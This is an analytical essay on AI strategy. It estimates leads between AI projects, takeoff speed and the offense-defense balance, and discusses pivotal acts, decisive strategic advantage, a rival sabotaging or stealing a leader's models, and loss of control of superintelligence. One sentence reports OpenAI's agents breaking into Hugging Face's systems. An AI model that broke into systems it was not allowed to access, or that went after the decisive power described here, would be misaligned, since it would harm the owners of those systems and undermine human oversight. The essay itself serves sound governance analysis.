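# How lead size, takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance shape AI strategy

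## The three variables and where estimates of them stand

AI strategy is the part of AI governance concerned with who should build very powerful AI, how quickly, and what anyone can do about rivals who build it carelessly. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines until humans fall far behind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary that strategists still use. Strategists disagree about what to do. Some want the leading project to use its head start to stop everyone else. Others want the United States to protect its lead over China and spend it on safety. Some want rival states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, while others want all parties to slow down under inspection. Another group expects powerful AI to spread whatever governments do, and would rather prepare society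 to withstand it.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about three variables: how far ahead the leading project is, how fast capability grows once AI speeds up AI research, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. All three concern the approach to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that such AI could arrive within three to five years if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. Many leaders of AI companies expect it will, but other researchers are more skeptical.

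### One act or many steps

In practice, choosing among the strategies means deciding whether one actor should act decisively or many actors should gradually change course together.

Strategists call the decisive version a pivotal act. The original definition, in the entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, covers any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The entry warns strongly against stretching this already very broad definition. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that changes the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

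Strategic debate mostly uses the term in a narrower sense, for one large action by one actor that ends the danger from rival, unsafe AI projects. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and describes the act as using an aligned AI (one that does what its operators intend) to halt all competing projects. Yudkowsky's best-known example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on.

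A pivotal process achieves the same change of course as a pivotal act, but through many people and institutions. The term comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. His example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole system, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch considers the process harder to coordinate but safer.

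A pivotal act requires an actor with the power to carry it out. Bostrom calls that power decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to let its holder override all rivals. He tied it to the ability to create a "singleton", a permanent world order with a single decision-making agency. Pimpale finds this too broad to test and proposes a tighter version, in which an actor has the advantage if it can, alone and with plausible political will, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues. Because of the condition about will, a virus that kills 99 percent of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, since no democracy would use it. The advantage doesn't require a war. An enforceable treaty that concentrates development in one international project and strongly punishes countries that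 defect would give it to the leading members collectively.

Critics doubt that intelligence alone gets anyone this far. New weapons need energy, physical experiments and integration into an existing military, as Pimpale notes in summarizing their objections. Secrets also leak, and a victim with a few surviving nuclear missiles can still make an attack ruinous for the attacker.

Whether to act alone or in steps depends on lead size, takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance. A project that is a few weeks ahead has only those weeks in which it alone could act. Working in steps through companies, legislatures and treaties may take years, which a very fast takeoff would not allow. The world can tolerate some careless projects if defenders can withstand attackers who have the same technology. Otherwise, somebody has to stop every careless project.

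Commenters on Critch's post stated these assumptions openly. A defender of pivotal acts forecast that some group will work out how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a human), that disaster will follow within a few years unless an act or a process finishes first, and that careful projects will be slower than careless ones. Another commenter replied that the disagreement comes from beliefs about continuity, since people who expect the world to change through many small shifts like processes, and people who expect sharp turns look for acts. Anyone who accepts the forecast's claims about speed and lead has little patience for extra procedure, while someone who rejects them can reasonably see a lab that plans a pivotal act as a danger in itself.

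### Lead

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading project's present capability, in calendar months unless stated otherwise. Nobody can observe that in advance, so analysts usually measure the lag, which is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best model today. The lead equals the lag only if the rival takes as long to make the same progress as the leader did. In a hypothetical case, a rival's best model matches the one the leader had six months ago, so the lag is six months. If the rival advances half as fast as the leader did over those six months, it will need twelve months to reach the leader's present capability, so the lead is twelve months.

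People also use "lead" for the gap between companies, the gap between the United States and China, and the gap between closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A large gap of one kind does little to support a strategy that relies on another.

Among companies, first place changes often. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has counted how long each model had the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

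This count makes companies look more evenly matched than they are, because a firm that overtakes its own model counts as a change at the top. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. OpenAI therefore led without a break for 194 days. The count also records a new leader whenever the top estimated score rises, however small the increase. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro kept first place with a score of 161.3 against 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a meaningless difference given the uncertainty of several points on each score. The count would also miss a much stronger model that a company had not released.

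Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better (differences within one index point count as a tie), and measures the time since that date. The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

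That analysis is dated because it predates any Chinese model passing OpenAI's o3 of April 2025, which several have since done. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scores 153.2. This is almost the same as the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which puts the lag at six months.

Other estimates are similar, and the best current figure is six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have been China's best model, because Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in the same week, scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what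 happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not draw on American labs' work. The article calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides in the leader's slipstream. One form of it is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Chinese labs also adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, train on the same specialized datasets more cheaply, read blog posts, and may benefit from espionage. If the estimate is right, drafting removes about half of the lead that the United States would otherwise have, and the size of the lead depends partly on what American companies release and how well they guard the rest. The estimate deserves less confidence than the measured lag because it describes a situation that has not happened.

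The newest reports differ on whether China is catching up with the US. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, Ahmed (2026) expects that the gap may reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Both can be right, because the first figure measures a difference in scores and the second measures time. Qwen3.7-Max scores only 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, yet China's lag on the same index is still half a year.

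Computing power is another measure of a national lead, and it bears more on future progress than on present models. Segal reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the more recent American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to one. The two sources may count different things, so their figures don't establish a trend. Both ratios are large given that Chinese labs lag by only half a year, which suggests that those labs gain a great deal from following the leaders and from efficient engineering.

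There is no agreed threshold for how big a lead is big enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer from anyone.

The figures for open-weight models overlap with those for China, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed. But a state that is six months behind is one more actor to bargain with or deter, while an open-weight release with the same lag gives the capability to anyone who can run it, and nobody can recall it.

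Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months on average between January and late May 2026, up from three months over the period from 2023 to October 2025. Its test was generous, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resamples of the benchmark data, which means only that the closed model was not clearly better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months. This stricter figure looks like the better one because it matches the lag implied by Epoch's measure of the gap in index points. That gap was eight points, which would take six months to cover at the frontier's rate of about 16 points a year, based on its rise of 11.3 points between August 2025 and April 2026.

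Even six months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private benchmarks can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower their scores.

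In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind leading closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. AISI based this on two results. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, of February 2026, on short, narrow tasks, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it matched only the older Claude Opus 4.5, of November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model in the comparison, also matched older closed systems, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

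A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of Epoch's index. The narrowing that AISI saw may have stopped, or the two sets of tests may differ; one reading from each isn't enough to tell which.

### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. It is separate from when this begins, so superintelligence could develop suddenly at a late date, or over several years starting soon.

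The idea of a very fast takeoff took hold before today's systems existed. Pimpale explains that Yudkowsky and others at first expected AI to be explicitly programmed, like an old-fashioned chess engine with a wider scope. Such a program would need no lengthy training and could revise itself quickly, so it might go from human level to strongly superintelligent in hours to weeks. Large language models need long training, so Pimpale infers a slow takeoff, over months to years. In that case, several projects might take off at about the same time, with none far ahead.

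The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that each big improvement will keep requiring a new training run. AI systems that do research might find improvements that don't need one. An older argument for fast takeoff has little to do with training time. In the discussion under Critch's post, the defender of pivotal acts argued that AGI would have qualitatively new kinds of cognition that earlier models lack and that would work across all the sciences at once. On that view, the record of language models is a poor guide to what comes after them.

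Researchers can measure the pace of progress now, while people still direct most of the work. The best-known measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. If each rate held for a year, horizons would grow about seventeenfold at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success in 80 percent of attempts.

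METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that range by then. A real acceleration in late 2026 could therefore fail to show up in this series.

Epoch's index has not hit the same ceiling and has climbed steadily. It rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, and that rate still held in September 2026, when Epoch AI gave OpenAI's newest model a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra*. If AI were already speeding up AI research by a large factor, we would expect the climb to accelerate, and so far it hasn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each point may take more research effort than the one before, in which case growing help from AI could be what keeps the rate steady. These series measure only the pace from which a takeoff would start,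 not takeoff speed itself.

### Offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is whether attacking or defending is easier when both sides have similar technology and put in equal effort. It can differ between fields, partly because attackers need different things. As Pimpale points out, a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a bioweapon requires a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. An AI that supplies expertise therefore removes more of the difficulty of a cyberattack than of a nuclear or biological attack.

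The evidence is also stronger for cyber than for biology. AISI reports that two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. There is no comparable evidence for biology. The only randomized laboratory trial of AI help for novices, from February 2026, used models from mid-2025, and as of October nobody had published such a trial with a 2026 model. Part of the reason is that a simulated network runs in software, while a laboratory trial needs people, lab space and months of work. The thin evidence in biology does not show that defenders are safe there.

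Rising scores on tests of attack capability do not by themselves show which side is gaining, because the tests measure how far an attacker gets but not what a defender could do with the same model and money. Suppose a new model cuts the cost of finding a serious software flaw from $100,000 to $1,000 for everyone. Attack scores would rise sharply. If developers run the model on their own code before release and fix what it finds, later attackers will find fewer flaws than they do today. But if fixes take months to reach the hospitals and water companies that use the software, attackers will have the advantage during those months.

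One recent experiment comes closer to directly measuring the contest between attackers and defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits before users received the update. The published code of a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, and users remain exposed until the new version ships. The model produced exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, but could still be too slow to protect users. The result is evidence that attackers have the advantage under current release practices. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because delivering fixes faster would remove much of that advantage.

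Defenders have the same models. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Delangue is talking about what defensive tools can do and Papadatos about how fast ordinary institutions adopt them. AISI also warns that a shorter open-weight lag leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, The Decoder reports.

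There are no measurements of the offense-defense balance for war between major powers, only conditions that an attacker would have to meet. Nuclear deterrence works as long as a country can retaliate after the worst possible first strike. Pimpale lists the ways AI might end deterrence: finding and disabling every missile and submarine, killing the leaders who would order retaliation, or shielding the attacker's population with missile defenses or shelters. Until one of these works reliably, an attacker has to expect retaliation, however good its AI is.

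### Plausible ranges

Only the lead has figures on which independent measurers roughly agree. The ranges for speed and balance rest largely on argument.

| Variable | Plausible range | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lead between companies | A few weeks to about six months | Epoch AI's record of time at the top of its index, for released models only; GPT-4's year in front is the exception |
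| US lead over China | Six to nine months; 13 to 14 if Chinese labs could not follow American ones | Benchmark lags from Epoch AI, CAISI and ChinaTalk; the upper end is also Ahmed's forecast |
| Closed models' lead over open-weight models | Four to eight months | Epoch AI and AISI; the upper end doubles Epoch's four months to allow for weaker results on private tests |
| Takeoff speed | From human level to strong superintelligence in anything from hours to years, with months to years likelier for language models | Pimpale's argument from training time; the present pace, with time horizons doubling every three to seven months, is only a starting point |
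| Offense-defense balance | Cyber: favors attack where updates arrive slowly, otherwise open. Biology and war between major powers: unknown | Epoch AI's Firefox experiment and tests of attack skill; no test yet gives attackers and defenders equal effort |

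## How lead, speed and balance change one another

The three variables affect one another, so nobody can choose their values separately. A short lead before takeoff can become a large advantage during it, and a fast takeoff can favor attackers even if the technology itself favors neither side.

### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

Suppose AI begins to speed up AI research once a project's systems pass some threshold of skill. Below the threshold, a project progresses at today's pace. Above it, the project progresses s times as fast. If the leader passes the threshold L months before its rival, it works at the faster pace for those L months. When the rival reaches the threshold, the leader is ahead by s times L months of progress at today's pace. For example, a four-month lead and a tenfold speed-up produce a gap of 40 months.

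The rival now works ten times faster too, so it will reach the leader's present capability in four months rather than 40. The lead in calendar time is unchanged, but the leader's AI is much further ahead of the rival's at any given moment. A fast takeoff therefore gives the leader a larger advantage but no extra time to use it. No more factory building, weapons testing or legislation will fit into those four months than before, unless AI speeds them up as well.

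This result assumes that each project speeds up only when it reaches the threshold, and only through its own work. The gap shrinks if the rival gets help earlier. The rival's own weaker AI might double its pace before the threshold, or the rival might steal a copy of the leader's model. In the extreme case, both projects draw on the same published ideas and speed up together. The table shows these cases for a four-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, using illustrative figures.

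| How the rival speeds up | Gap in ordinary progress | Time the rival needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Only when it passes the threshold itself | 40 months | 4 months |
| Its weaker AI already doubles its pace before the threshold | 20 months | 2 months |
| It steals a month-old copy of the leader's model and has the chips to use it | 10 months | 1 month |
| Both projects speed up together on shared ideas | 4 months | 12 days |

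### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

A well-known argument failed because of the difference between the first and last rows. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff is gradual and many projects take part, though many people had concluded otherwise. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910.

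If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo thought the leading AI project could keep such a lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones, so it would not have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

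He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that the argument "was wrong" because he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. Two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows, as in the first row of the table. But suppose the leading project makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. That research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through this kind of takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

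Kokotajlo still believes that the lead a project needs gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of the necessary size are fairly common today. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and he agreed that this might be the better model. If it is, a shared speed-up harms the leader less than the retraction suggests. The leader in the last row is still four months of ordinary progress ahead after the speed-up, so it keeps its superiority but has 12 days to use it instead of four months. The speed-up doesn't increase that superiority either, and a lead of four months of ordinary progress gives no one a decisive advantage today.

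A decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff therefore depends on how much of the acceleration happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guesses that a company would probably gain such an advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he doesn't derive the figure. A country with a six-month lead, about what the United States has over China, would need a sixtyfold speed-up and no leaks to reach his standard of a 30-year gap. Even this assumes that a year of AI progress brings a year of military progress, which is doubtful for anything that has to be built and tested.

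### Copying, theft and shared suppliers

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, disagree mainly about how much leaks during a takeoff. Davidson's Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts with economic growth. When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. If advanced AI lets countries turn output into more labor, and labor into more output, growth may become superexponential, meaning the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. An early lead in size would then widen. In the essay's equation, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy that starts at twice the size of another will be six times the other's size by the time the smaller one has grown by two thirds.

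Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. If the United States kept its present quarter of world output, the rest of the world could trade without it and outgrow it. The United States would need more than half of world output to prevent this, which Davidson considers plausible for a country that leads in AI. For comparison, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

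Davidson has more trouble answering the objection that others could copy the leader's technology. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of performance against computing time, made reasoning models much easier for others to reproduce. Customers can distill any AI that a company sells and take apart any robot. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would cost its own companies a great deal of money, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere and American AI companies would earn the most by helping to run them. But the new robots would then be built abroad.

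Kokotajlo answered in the essay's comments that leaks and copying happen at human speed. If one country is advancing 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere still need months to dissect its products, and what they learn will be obsolete by the time they can use it. His 2019 post gave the example of the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also expects spying to become harder once AI systems do the research, because few or no humans will know the secrets. He reckons that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed is like a 50-year lead in military technology.

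Davidson replied that if AI makes designing a product 100 times faster, it should make copying one at least as fast, since the copier starts with clues. But he was picturing a rival country with similarly capable AI, while Kokotajlo was picturing people without it. For the case in between, where the rival's AI is superhuman but six months old, Kokotajlo said copying would speed up by less than 100 times, by an amount that depends on takeoff speed. Davidson accepted that a very fast takeoff could leave the copier too slow to catch up. Leaks therefore shrink a lead more in a slow takeoff, when the rival's AI is nearly as good as the leader's, than in a fast one.

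If ChinaTalk is right that drafting halves the American lead, much of the leader's progress now reaches its followers. A takeoff under these conditions would start closer to the last row of the table than to the first, and would move toward the first only if the leader stopped publishing and selling its best work.

Shared suppliers also limit how far a leader can get ahead. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no country can make such chips alone without a large temporary loss of output. Davidson points out that ASML could wait six months and deal with whoever is in second place. Kokotajlo thinks a project with superintelligence would get around the company by hacking it, buying it or outbidding it for its own suppliers. That answer is persuasive only if the leader needs very little new hardware before its AI can do these things.

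### How large the speed-up could be

The kind of takeoff affects the lead as well as the speed. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, improve the design of chips, and speed up the whole process of making chips. An explosion in software alone would need no new hardware, so it would bypass the hardware suppliers and probably concentrate power in one company or country. If chip production has to speed up as well, power would spread across many countries and industries.

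Forethought's model of a software explosion depends mainly on one parameter, r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. If r is above one, this extra labor more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below one, progress slows. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before when r is 2, and twice as long when r is 0.5.

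Forethought simulated what would happen once AI could do all of this research itself. It found a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. The tenfold speed-up in the examples above is therefore near the high end of Forethought's estimates, and a sixtyfold one is far beyond it. But the simulation may give too little probability to very dramatic explosions. Its assumptions about how far software can improve came largely from interviews, and in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors accepted that a much wider range would be fair.

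The most serious doubt about the model is whether software can keep improving without more computing power. Researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments, so at some point adding researchers or making them faster may only leave them waiting for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections. Economists model the problem with a formula for how well one input can replace another. In an illustrative version where labor and computing power count equally and are poor substitutes, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double the pace of progress.

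A commenter on that note thought this use of the formula was confused, and imagined a world with the same chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Applied to Bob's world, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could do little better than Bob, which is hard to believe when today's labs already do far better with ordinary staff. The low ceiling comes from assuming that labor and computing power are in balance at the moment of the calculation, which the commenter considers an astonishing coincidence because computing power has been growing much faster than labor. This is a good reason to distrust precise ceilings, but it doesn't remove the bottleneck. If labs are already short of chips rather than people, adding AI researchers will help even less than the formula predicts.

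### When deployed defenses fall behind

Takeoff speed affects the offense-defense balance through delay. Attackers rarely have the newest AI, and defenders take time to deploy it across all the systems they protect. Suppose attackers use technology *a* months behind the frontier, while the defenses in place are *d* months behind. Attackers are ahead by (*d* − *a*) months of ordinary progress. If the frontier moves *s* times faster and the delays stay the same, they are ahead by *s* × (*d* − *a*) months of ordinary progress.

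Suppose defenses are nine months behind the latest technology and attackers are four months behind. Attackers then have a five-month advantage. If progress becomes ten times faster and these delays stay the same, that advantage will equal 50 months of progress at the current pace. Attackers have this advantage even if attack and defense would be evenly matched with equally recent technology. Hospitals that could cope with attackers five months ahead at the current pace might have no chance against attackers 50 months ahead.

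Speed multiplies the advantage of whichever side has the shorter delay. If defenses were only three months behind and attackers still four, the same tenfold speed-up would put defenders ten months ahead instead of one. Which side has the shorter delay matters more than the size of the difference, and it can vary between systems. The same takeoff may help a browser that updates itself within days and ruin a water company with ten-year-old control software. AI could also shorten d by writing and testing fixes, though someone still has to approve them and interrupt a working system to install them.

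The lead affects the calculation through a. If the leading labs guarded their work so well that the best AI available to attackers was 13 months old, defenses nine months behind the labs would be four months ahead of the attackers, or 40 after the speed-up. Good security at the leading project therefore helps ordinary defenders if the project gives them early access. If it keeps its best models from defenders too, d grows along with a and the benefit disappears. A theft has the opposite effect, because it can suddenly cut a to a few weeks.

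### More investment can reverse the balance

Better AI also lets both sides do more of everything, which can change the offense-defense balance even when neither side is behind. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled several kinds of conflict and found that in many of them, growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

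Finding flaws in software is a good example. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10 percent of them, the attacker will know of about nine that the defender hasn't found. If each side finds 50 percent, the number rises to 25. At 90 percent it falls back to nine, and at 99 percent to about one, because the defender has found almost all of them. These numbers are illustrative, but the same logic applies to an invasion. Small armies leave gaps along a border that a slightly larger attacking force can exploit, while very large armies can cover all of it.

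This gives some reason to hope that a fast takeoff would carry software security quickly through the dangerous middle. The hope depends on both sides searching equally well. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws while the defender, using older AI, finds 50 percent, the attacker has 45 usable flaws, more than at any point when they were equal. The defender's delay can therefore cancel the benefit of scale during the takeoff itself. The hope also depends on a limited supply of flaws. AI that writes huge amounts of new code may add flaws as fast as other AI removes them, and in biology no one can patch the human body the way they patch a browser.

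New kinds of weapons and defenses could upset the balance again before it settles. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* predicts a century of military advances in less than a decade, including far more destructive weapons and near-impenetrable missile defenses that would repeatedly upend deterrence. If that is right, the offense-defense balance may not stay the same throughout a fast takeoff. A strategy that relies on stable deterrence would have to survive every change, because an attacker would need only one favorable period long enough to act.

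### How the balance changes what rivals do

Where attack is easy, a smaller advantage is enough to defeat a rival, so a given lead is worth more. It is also harder to keep, because rivals can see its value and have more reason to attack the leader or steal from it before it can use the lead. Where defense is strong, rivals have less to fear from being behind and are less desperate to end a lead, so it may last longer.

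The early Cold War shows that a country with a usable lead does not always attack. Pimpale recounts that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Both sides knew that the advantage would be short, since the Soviet Union had its own program and spies to guide it. Some senior American officers argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower was appalled by the number of people it would kill. An AI advantage that could bring victory without bloodshed would remove much of that restraint. Pimpale expects that an actor willing to use such an advantage would do so at the first workable opportunity, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up.

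Speed also affects when a rival would act. In the tenfold example, a rival falls another nine months of ordinary progress behind for every month it waits after the leader passes the threshold. A government that plans to steal or sabotage the leader's models would gain most by doing so before the threshold, when it has the least evidence that the leader is about to pull away.

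## Published maps from assumptions to strategies

Some strategists state their assumptions about AI, vary them, and recommend a strategy for each combination. Different strategists vary different assumptions, so they can give conflicting advice about the same situation.

### Superintelligence, copying and China

The *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) builds eight possible worlds from three questions with two answers each. Jake Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI can reach superintelligence or will remain limited for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on adopting and imitating what others invent.

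Each answer changes the advice in a consistent way. If superintelligence is possible, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify huge spending at the frontier. If not, putting existing AI to use matters more. The United States gains by protecting its chips, models and expertise if copying is hard. Otherwise, it gains more by spreading its systems abroad before rivals spread theirs. If China is racing, all of this becomes more urgent and the case for public spending is stronger.

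| | Superintelligence is possible | Progress hits limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is hard, China races | World One: mobilize industry, tighten export controls and security, consider mutual limits with China | World Five: fund research and manufacturing for the long term, get American systems into wide use early |
| Copying is hard, China doesn't race | World Two: protect the lead, pace development for safety, share access with allies | World Six: use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
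| Copying is easy, China races | World Three: build resilience while racing defensively | World Seven: spread American systems abroad, open or widely license safe versions |
| Copying is easy, China doesn't race | World Four: consider holding back, or use a brief lead to block others or build defenses | World Eight: make American and allied systems the world's default |

In World One, the first side to reach superintelligence could gain an advantage the other cannot quickly reproduce. Sullivan and Feldman therefore consider a second Manhattan Project, perhaps using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad power over industry. The government would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to secure, and several competing labs, which might find answers faster. Washington and Beijing might also agree to limit development until safety work catches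 up, since neither wants to lose control of a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman expect such an agreement to be fragile because verification is hard and each side could gain so much by cheating. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop everyone else from developing it.

These recommendations conflict. A crash program would make an American victory more likely, but it would also give Beijing good reason to doubt that Washington would honor a limit.

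World Two is calmer because China isn't competing at the frontier. The United States wouldn't need a crash program and could slow down on its own to let safety work keep up. It would still have to guard its models and prevent China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World Two into World One when the lead matters most. China's present intentions are therefore a better guide to the years before superintelligence than to the years after.

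In World Three, secrecy can't keep dangerous capabilities scarce, so the main task is to prepare computer networks, public health, infrastructure and the military to withstand them. A single national champion would add little security, since rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Sullivan and Feldman would still keep the United States at the frontier, because even a short period behind a rival could leave it exposed. If copying is easy because China can make good enough chips itself, export controls are almost useless, but if China relies on theft or distillation, they can still slow it down. A joint agreement to limit development might be more achievable here than in World One, because both governments would fear superintelligence reaching terrorists and rogue states, and because easy copying should keep a cheater's advantage short.

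In World Four, the United States would be the sole leader for a short time. The case for holding back is stronger because a breakthrough would soon spread to everyone, but China might be racing in secret and some other actor might get ahead. If the United States proceeded anyway, it could use its brief lead to block others or to strengthen its own and its allies' defenses.

Without superintelligence, misuse is a bigger concern than loss of control, and the main competition is over whose AI the rest of the world adopts. Some advice for World One would then backfire. In World Seven, for example, strict export controls could slow the spread of American systems while China got around them by copying.

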